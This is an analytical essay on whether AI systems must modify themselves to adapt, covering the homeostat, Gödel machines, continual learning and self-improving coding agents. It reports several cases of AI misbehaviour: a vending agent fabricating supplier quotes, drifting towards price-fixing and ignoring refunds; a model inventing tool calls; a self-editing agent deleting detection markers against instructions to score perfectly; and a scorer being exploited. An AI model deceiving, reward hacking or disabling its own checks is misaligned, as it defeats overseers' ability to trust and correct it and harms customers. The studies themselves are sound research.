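Weak tools are the easiest cause of failure to fix, because engineers can replace them without changing the model. Claudius could not reliably price goods above cost until its inventory system displayed the cost. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the freelance projects with a harness that used typed commands and 0.8 percent with one that operated a graphical desktop. Newer models probably use tools better, but much of this improvement is due to the people who built the tools.

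Limited memory does not fully explain the agents' failures. The agents in Vending-Bench could see only their most recent 30,000 tokens (word pieces), but they could also keep notes. When Backlund and Petersson gave one model 10,000 or 60,000 tokens instead, it did worse with more tokens. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up. It wrote a long summary every simulated day but never reread one. At least in these runs, the agents often had the information but did not use it. Newer models have improved, since Opus 5 could not have earned its record balance if it had stopped selling after a few months, as the early models usually did.

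Newer models have made less progress in judging people. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad decisions came from its training to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. Firmer instructions reduced the discounts, but employees then found other ways to take advantage of Claudius. Similarly, researchers found new attacks on KataGo after its developer had trained it against the old one. Claudius did not routinely consider what customers stood to gain from the claims they made. Unfamiliar games do not test for this, because nobody in them lies to the player.

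Unclear goals may become a bigger problem as models improve. In Vending-Bench, the agent's goal is to finish with as much money as possible. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. In six runs of a version where several agents compete, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds.

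Opus 4.8 had behaved better and earned much less. Andon Labs found no case of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in other recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. A shop's owner would want it to make money, obey the law and pay refunds when it should, but the benchmark measures only how much money it makes.

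## The argument that adaptation requires a system to modify itself

Most of the systems described so far had stopped changing by the time anyone used them. Deep Blue's engineers fixed its chess patterns in silicon, and KataGo kept losing to the same trick because its weights were frozen. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, promised to end its discounts and was offering them again within days. Some researchers draw a general conclusion from failures like these, which is that a machine can't adapt to the real world unless it can modify itself. The reasoning has three steps:

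1. An open environment brings situations that the designers did not foresee.
2. A system with a fixed structure can respond only in ways that the structure allows.
3. So a system that adapts to an open environment must change its own structure.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. A fixed structure might allow a wide range of responses, including good ones that nobody planned. The designers of a pocket calculator never thought of most of the sums that people enter, yet it adds them correctly. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that every fixed structure is too narrow for an open environment.

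### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had built a machine called the homeostat in 1948, wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn. His standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but later it settles at a comfortable distance. In Ashby's terms, an animal has adapted when its behaviour keeps certain essential variables, such as its temperature, within safe limits.

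The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the centre, which pushed their magnets. Each unit's settings determined how strongly, and in which direction, an incoming current pushed its magnet. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, but with others, a small disturbance made them swing further and further out.

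This is ordinary feedback, but Ashby added another loop. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch moved that unit to the next of 25 positions, each with different settings. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers, so the new settings were no more likely to work than the old ones. The switch moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet stayed within bounds. The four switches together offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Di Paolo (2006) calls this arrangement double feedback because, in addition to the usual loop between behaviour and environment, the essential variables act on the parameters that produce the behaviour.

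In one test, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting the homeostat tried restored stability. He reversed it again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tried complications that he hadn't thought of when he built the machine, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, and the homeostat still found stable settings. Ashby compared it with an aeroplane's autopilot. If a mechanic connected the autopilot to the wing controls the wrong way round, it would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, whereas a homeostat would keep changing its settings until the plane flew level.

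According to the British Library (2016), Ashby thought the homeostat's return to equilibrium was equivalent to the brain's ability to learn, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener called his idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

Ashby pointed out that whether a machine like the homeostat changes depends on which parts of it one counts. The homeostat coped with unforeseen conditions by changing its own settings, which seems to confirm the argument, and an observer who watches only the magnets sees it replace one way of behaving with another. But when the switches are counted too, it is a single machine that follows the same laws throughout. Its wiring diagram stays the same, and it never leaves its list of 390,625 combinations. On this wider view, the homeostat is a counterexample to step 3.

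### Why the parts must adapt separately

The homeostat had no lasting memory. If it adapted to one set of conditions and then to another, it lost the first adaptation and had to start again when the old conditions returned. When Ashby alternated between two conditions, the machine kept changing until it reached a setting that was stable in both. He compared such a setting to a snake's way of moving, which works in both undergrowth and water.

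He then calculated why this method can't explain human learning. Suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, that the chances are independent, and that the machine takes one second on average to find a setting for one environment. A setting that suits N environments then takes

t = 10^N / 10 seconds

For three environments, this is 100 seconds. For 20 environments, it is about 3.2 billion centuries.

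The same problem arises when a machine has many variables to stabilise. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each has a probability p of one half of becoming stable in any second:

| How the variables become stable | Ashby's formula | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/p^N | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | N/p | About 33 minutes |
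| Independently, each keeping its success | Roughly 1/p | 2 seconds for a typical variable, about 11 for the slowest |

Ashby printed shorter times for the last two cases than his own formulas give, but the contrast with the first case is just as great. A large system can adapt by trial and error only if it keeps what already works in one part while other parts go on changing.

Completely separate parts would not be enough, because they also have to work together. When a person chews, for example, the right movement of the tongue depends on what the teeth are doing. Ashby therefore looked for systems whose parts are only partly and temporarily independent. A learner driver who changes gear may find the car heading for the pavement, but with practice learns to steer and change gear without one disturbing the other.

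A system that can change itself also needs a signal that change is needed. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who was insensitive to pain but otherwise seemed normal. Several times, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Ashby had chosen the limit that triggered a change in the homeostat, but a household robot would need to detect far more kinds of mistake.

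### A machine that has to prove its improvements

The homeostat changed its settings at random. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead designed a machine that can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, called the proof searcher, starts from axioms (statements that it takes as true) and looks for useful theorems. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, the costs of computing, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher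 generates possible replacement programs, together with attempts to prove that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program)

As soon as it has a proof, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps running its present program, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better replacement it would find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns one point a second. A replacement that takes 10 seconds to install and then earns two points a second would yield 1,980 points, compared with 1,000 for no change. But if the present searcher would find a program that earns four points a second after another 100 seconds, waiting would yield 100 + 900 × 4 = 3,700 points. The inequality is then false, unless the first replacement would also lead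 to the better program.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the designers can state the utility function formally and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they help. With limited time, it also misses those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber acknowledges both limits. Consistent axioms can also be false. If a kitchen robot's axioms implied that plates never break, the robot could prove that a faster way of stacking them was better, even though it would break them. Designers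 can reduce this risk by assuming less about the environment, but the machine can then prove less.

The Gödel machine also doesn't show that self-modification is necessary. Schmidhuber compares it with Marcus Hutter's program HSEARCH, which can never change its own code. For any well-defined problem, HSEARCH is as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from a factor slightly above 1 and a fixed delay. The delay can be enormous, and Schmidhuber says that programs of this type are typically slowed by a factor far greater than 10^1000. A Gödel machine could remove such slowdowns if it found proofs that changing its code would help, but it would have to find the first proof with its original, slow searcher.

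Rewriting its code therefore only makes the system faster. That could be decisive in practice, since an answer that arrives too late is useless, and Ashby likewise treated success at the millionth trial as failure. But the claim that self-modification makes a system faster is weaker than the claim that a fixed program cannot adapt. Schmidhuber's paper contains a design and proofs but no working machine. Programs that do rewrite their own code usually rely on tests instead of proofs.

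### Thórisson's constructivist AI

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, based his version of the argument on how engineers work. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he calls the usual methods "constructionist" because the designer builds every module by hand, like a construction worker. In *A New Constructivist AI* (2012), he blames this approach for systems that work only in a limited field and break easily. He adds that no existing design combined attention, analogy-making and learning across the whole system. He wanted "constructivist" systems that would generate their own code and organise their own architecture.

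Conscious Entities' *Self assembly consciousness* (2010) observed that he gave no detailed recipe for building one. His criticism fits Deep Blue and Watson well, since their engineers designed thousands of chess patterns and dozens of scoring components. It fits language models less well, because engineers choose the architecture of a neural network but don't write its weights by hand. A fixed training procedure produces most of what the model can do, so there is at least one alternative to both building a system by hand and having it build itself.

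Thórisson's own definition of self-adaptation doesn't require a change of structure either. *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* defines it as a system changing its own "operation, behavior, or structure" to achieve its goals better in a particular environment, so a system that changes only its behaviour would qualify. Thórisson also assumes that a designer supplies the main goals, much as evolution gave living things a drive to survive.

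Thórisson and Minsky (2022) later argued in *The Future of AI Research* that general intelligence requires a single architecture that can represent causes, build up knowledge step by step without supervision, and give that knowledge meaning by reasoning from experience. These demanding requirements mostly concern what the system knows. A system could acquire knowledge throughout its life without redesigning the architecture that stores it.

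### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Roli, Jaeger and the biologist Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no algorithm can adapt as living things do. Ashby would hardly have accepted this conclusion, although Kauffman's earlier book *The Origins of Order* took some of its inspiration from him, according to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman take general intelligence to include choosing one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and using common sense, as well as learning and reasoning. This is a broader requirement than learning new tasks efficiently.

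The argument begins with the uses of ordinary objects. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but people also use it to open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. A car's engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can write a complete list of such uses, because they depend on what people want to do and what else is available. One use also doesn't logically imply another. Someone who knows that an engine block can hold down paper can't deduce from this that it can open a coconut.

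Roli and colleagues then argue that an algorithm can work only with the kinds of objects, properties and actions that its program already defines. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, like a child with a box of LEGO bricks. If the child also gets scissors and sticky tape, the original list of bricks and connections no longer covers everything the child can make. They conclude that general intelligence, as they define it, is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

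This conclusion would also apply to self-modifying programs, because a program that rewrites its code produces another program for the same computer. Roli and colleagues think the important difference is that organisms make and maintain themselves, and therefore have needs and goals of their own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops this contrast between self-manufacturing organisms and algorithms. On this view, rewriting code or weights would not help, but building a machine out of living cells might. The argument supports step 2, but not the kind of self-modification AI researchers usually have in mind.

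The argument is also weaker than it looks, because an algorithm doesn't need a complete list of uses to find a new one. Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a short set of grammatical rules can produce sentences that no one has written before. Similarly, a robot controller that can move its gripper freely can already produce the movements needed to crack a coconut on an engine block, even if no engineer thought of that use or programmed an action for it.

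The difficulty is finding that sequence. Roli and colleagues describe a robot that must open a coconut with an engine block and explores by moving at random. It may learn that the block has hard corners, but it doesn't know that this matters, and it gets no reward until the coconut breaks. This serious problem resembles the case Ashby calculated, in which everything has to go right at once. But the problem is search time, which a robot can reduce if it already knows something about hard objects and nuts. Roli and colleagues would answer that the discovery was then already implicit in the program. By that standard, many human discoveries would also be implicit in what people had already learned.

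Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in a forum thread, *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that language models do have such a history, long-term in their weights and short-term in the text they are working with. The reply is right about memory, since the same request can produce a different answer after a different conversation, but it doesn't show that a model wants anything. Roli and colleagues concede that experiments may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency. If so, their argument may be about what organisms are, and it sets no clear limit on the tasks a machine can perform.

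### What counts as structure

A laptop's processor has the same circuits whether it runs a chess program or a tax program. Computer scientists call such a machine universal because, with enough memory and time, it can run any program that another computer can. At the level of hardware, step 2 is therefore true but hardly restrictive. The argument is persuasive only if it specifies which level of the system is fixed.

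A very simple program shows how a system can adapt with fixed code. It estimates the chance that a coin will land heads as

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

Before any tosses, the estimate is 1/2. After eight heads in ten tosses, it is 9/12, or 75 percent. The program has adapted to a biased coin that its designer never saw, and only two stored numbers have changed.

If the coin instead alternates strictly between heads and tails, the program's estimate will stay at or near 50 percent forever, because the program counts heads and ignores their order. Step 2 is right that a fixed method of learning limits which patterns a system can pick up. Either a person or the program itself would have to add a rule about order. A more general program could instead search through many possible rules from the start, as HSEARCH does, without changing its own code. The more rules it considers, the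 longer the search may take.

Neural networks can change at several levels:

| What changes | Example | What ends the change |
|---|---|---|
| The text a model is working with | A language model learning an unfamiliar game | The harness deletes the text, or the session ends |
| Saved notes | Claudius's records of its shop | Someone deletes them, or the model fails to read them |
| Weights | AlphaProof training during the Mathematical Olympiad | Later training overwrites them |
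| Code or architecture | A Gödel machine after a rewrite | Another rewrite |

Language models already adapt at the first two levels. With its weights frozen, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by keeping track of what it had tried. This result is evidence against the claim that adaptation always requires a change of weights or code.

A defender of the argument can reply that such adaptation is limited and temporary. A model can take in only so much text at once, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse at such games when its harness discarded its earlier reasoning. Saved notes last longer, and a system can store them without a fixed limit. But the model has to find the right note and act on it, which the early vending-machine agents often failed to do. Some skills, such as knowing how hard to grip a greasy pan, are also difficult to write down.

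### Training that never stops

The obvious alternative is to let the weights keep changing during use. This kind of continual learning has two separate problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, where a network that learns something new gets worse at what it learned before, as the homeostat did. The other is loss of plasticity, where the network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better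 than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse.

In another experiment, the researchers began with five classes of images and added five more at a time until there were 100. They kept training the network on the old classes as well, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first, the earlier training helped, but after 40 classes the network began to fall behind one retrained from scratch at each stage. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

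They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard learning method worked until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about three million steps and then deteriorated. After 20 million steps, it failed in every trial.

The researchers found that many of the networks' units, or artificial neurons, had become almost inactive or were duplicating one another. They countered this with a method called continual backpropagation, which continues ordinary training but occasionally resets a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score for each unit:

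new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit with a weak output or weak connections to the next layer gets a low score. When the method resets a unit, it assigns new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb what the network already does. The new unit can't be reset again until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, the method replaced about one unit in the last layer for every 200 training updates.

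With continual backpropagation, the image networks kept their ability to learn over 5,000 tasks, and the ant coped with repeated changes of friction. Simpler methods that kept the weights small also helped in several of the tests. Like the homeostat, continual backpropagation tries random changes and keeps what works, but it replaces only the least useful pieces, whereas the homeostat replaced a unit's whole group of settings at once.

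Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks, because a systematic study of large language models would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each. They also say that plasticity loss may not occur when the number of tasks is small. Their results therefore don't show how soon a large language model would lose the ability to learn, or whether the same remedy would work for it.

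Later work on language models has focused more on forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), researchers at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could already answer. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent when they let all the weights change, but by only 11 percent when they changed just the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways. We would expect this from Ashby's calculation, since most of the system kept what already worked. But the test covered only factual questions, and the researchers decided what the model should learn and when.

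### Lasting change without a new architecture

The defensible version of the argument is that a system must change in some lasting way to keep adapting. If it retains nothing from one day to the next, it has to solve the same problems again. The change can be to its saved notes, weights or code, but it must leave most of the system's existing abilities intact.

A system can adapt without redesigning its own architecture or rewriting its learning procedure, so the stronger claim that it must do so is false. In the experiments on plasticity, the networks went on learning thousands of new tasks using a fixed learning procedure written by people. A system that improves its own learning procedure may learn faster, but showing this requires comparing it with a fixed procedure that gets the same data and computing time.

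It remains unclear whether a system can adapt by keeping notes alone or must also change its weights. Engineers could test this with two identical household robots in similar kitchens. One would keep notes while its weights stayed frozen, and the other would train every night on the day's events. After a year, the robot with notes might be just as good at remembering where the cups go and whose letters to leave on the table, but the retrained robot would probably be better at handling a new dishwasher whose racks stick.

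## Programs that rewrite their own code or weights

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite its code only after proving that the change will help, but nobody can find such proofs for realistic programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with testing. The system edits its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps earlier versions in an archive so it can build on any of them.

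### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a very simple harness. The harness has a tool for running commands and another that can only show or overwrite whole files. The agent can edit the harness but not the model's weights. Each of the 80 rounds has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
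3. The parent makes the improvement by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system picks parents at random, with chances proportional to

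weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 percent and has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This helps the system escape dead ends. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

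One benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problems from Python projects, and the agent's score on it rose from 20 to 50 percent. The other, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in several programming languages. On the 50 Polyglot exercises used for selection, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent, but on the whole benchmark it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Some of this gap is expected, because the agent that scores highest on 50 exercises has usually been a little lucky.

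The successful edits were sensible and modest. The agent gave itself a tool for viewing selected lines of a file and another for replacing text without overwriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. It eventually performed about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

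To find out what produced the gains, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive was essential, but self-editing mattered less than the system's name suggests. When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points gained with the full method. The other 11 points are evidence that improved agents make better improvements. So is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3 percent in the full method and 32.5 percent when the starting agent made all the edits. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent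 with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

### Other models and other tasks

The researchers then moved the best agents' harnesses to models and benchmarks that had played no part in selecting them:

| Harness evolved on | Tested on | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
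| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The harness that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well, but the one that evolved on Polyglot, using o3-mini, hardly helped the two Claude models. A gain of just over one point is too small to be evidence of generality, though Zhang and colleagues count it as such. In a test across programming languages, a harness that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one that evolved on all the languages.

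All these tasks involve programming, and the system could change only its harness. The model's weights, the tests, the rule for picking parents and o1's instructions for diagnosing failures stayed fixed. Replacing the model the harness had evolved on with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the evolved harness's score by 9.5 points, although the newer model did no better than the older one in the starting harness.

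### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to invent tool use when its record of a task grew long. It would write that it had run the tests and they had all passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues tasked the system with fixing this. The harness added a special marker to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

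One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting invented tool calls and removing them. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had deleted the code that added the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could therefore still invent tool calls without being detected.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They noticed the cheating here because they read the edits. When they inspected the main coding runs, they found no answers copied from the tests, and the gains on other benchmarks also make such copying unlikely.

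### The successors of 2026

Several newer systems change how the search picks a parent or plans an edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants have done, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) plans an edit by comparing several attempts, such as two agents' attempts at the same task, rather than working from a single failure as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a task.

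Scores have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites results of 34 and 47 tasks solved out of a set of 60 from SWE-bench (56.7 and 78.3 percent). The higher score came from a system running Qwen3.6, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures don't measure how much self-editing has improved. The paper also mentions AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of its own code only if it passes a hidden evaluation. This makes it harder for a program to exploit quirks of the visible test, but a hidden test can have loopholes too.

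*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that is most relevant to general intelligence. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the fact that editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that improves on its programming tests should also get better at editing itself. This does not hold for other tasks, since an agent that learns to write better poems does not become better at changing its own code. A hyperagent therefore contains one part that does the task and another that proposes changes, and it can edit both.

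On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots. The researchers then used hyperagents that had evolved on those two tasks to produce agents for a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. That part had developed general methods, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking the scores of earlier versions.

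This is better evidence of transfer than the Darwin Gödel Machine provides, because paper review and mathematics grading have little in common. The system transferred a way of improving agents, but the researchers still had to supply a scored set of tasks in the new field. The language model and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

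### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes a language model's weights instead of its code. SEAL gives the model a short passage, and the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. Standard training then adjusts the weights to fit the passage and the statements. The model must then answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

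A second loop trains the model to write more useful statements. For each passage, the model writes five lists, and the researchers test the effect of each one separately. They then train the model to write more like the list that led to the best answers. After two rounds of this, with 50 passages in each, the scores on new passages were:

| Training material for each passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
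| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before the second loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's statements, after the second loop | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, although the model could understand such passages when they were in its prompt. The model retained the content when it trained on several restatements of it. But when it learned 200 passages together, the second loop added only 2.8 points (from 41.0 to 43.8 percent), compared with 7.3 points for a single passage.

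Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on the static ARC puzzles, with a very small model. The model chose from a list of ways to train itself, such as rotating the example grids to get more examples or changing the number of passes through them. On eight test puzzles with five tries each, its choices led to the right answer in 29 of 40 tries (72.5 percent), compared with 20 percent before it had learned to choose. A training recipe designed by people solved all eight, but the researchers had selected puzzles that this recipe could solve.

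The test passages and puzzles were new to the models but of the same kinds as those in training. The researchers used one model for passages and another for puzzles, so the results don't show whether learning to study texts would help a model study anything else.

SEAL also forgets. When it learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, though they did not collapse. Its training had not rewarded it for remembering them. *STABLE* (2025) describes a version that checks each proposed update for forgetting and rejects or scales down any that cause too much.

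SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage in the second loop, and checking one list takes 30 to 45 seconds because the model has to be retrained each time. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions, which would remove the need for questions written by people but would also let the model raise its score by asking easy ones.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

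AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, has improved some of the programs that help to train Google's Gemini models, on which it runs, though it does not change its own code or weights. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiled code. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time, which limits how much time further improvements to it could save.

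A faster routine is useful whatever the new model is trained to do, but AlphaEvolve itself needs new preparation for each problem. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

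*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a large set of experiments with AlphaEvolve. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, described on his blog a case in which the scoring program was too lenient. The task was to arrange points so that certain distances were equal, and the program accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny error. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in practically the same place, which made the distances close enough to equal to pass.

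### AI research done by AI

A company that builds AI can change everything these systems had to leave fixed, including the tests. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic measured the share itself and used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is not independent evidence.

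The 26 percent figure also doesn't mean that research went 26 percent faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If the robot picks 26 percent of the apples, but a person could have picked those in a tenth of the day, the robot saves at most a tenth of the day.

Speeding up one stage of research also exposes the slower ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become Anthropic's bottleneck. If a stage takes up a fraction f of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

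1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster, a formula known as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.8. Even instant coding could not more than double its speed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI has published some, including a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This proves heavy use, but spending is a cost of research and is weak evidence of its results.

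METR measured results from outside, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 percent each. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, although the contest has an exact, automatic score, which suits AI agents best.

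Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strongly better AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to accelerate by itself, with no additional researchers or computing power. They call a training method more efficient if it needs less computing power to produce a model of a given ability. In their basic model, progress accelerates if

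a + b × c > 1

A 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the models' capabilities by c percent, and a 1 percent rise in capabilities raises the rate at which efficiency improves by b percent. The remaining number, a, is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, and it is low if good ideas become harder to find.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.2, b is 1.5 and c is 0.4. The sum is then 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 13 percent, so the feedback helps but progress still slows. If b were 2.5, the sum would be 1.2, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 15 percent.

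For their estimate from real data, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Engineers' reports suggest that the actual gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it has been growing. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence about the present but weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

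An acceleration could also stop early. If training consists of two processes that use equal computing power, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one of them, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress might accelerate only in tasks that a computer can check easily, such as making code run faster, though they think the acceleration could eventually spread to other tasks. Until then, agents could become far better at shortening training runs while still selling goods at a loss.

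## The case against general AI arriving soon

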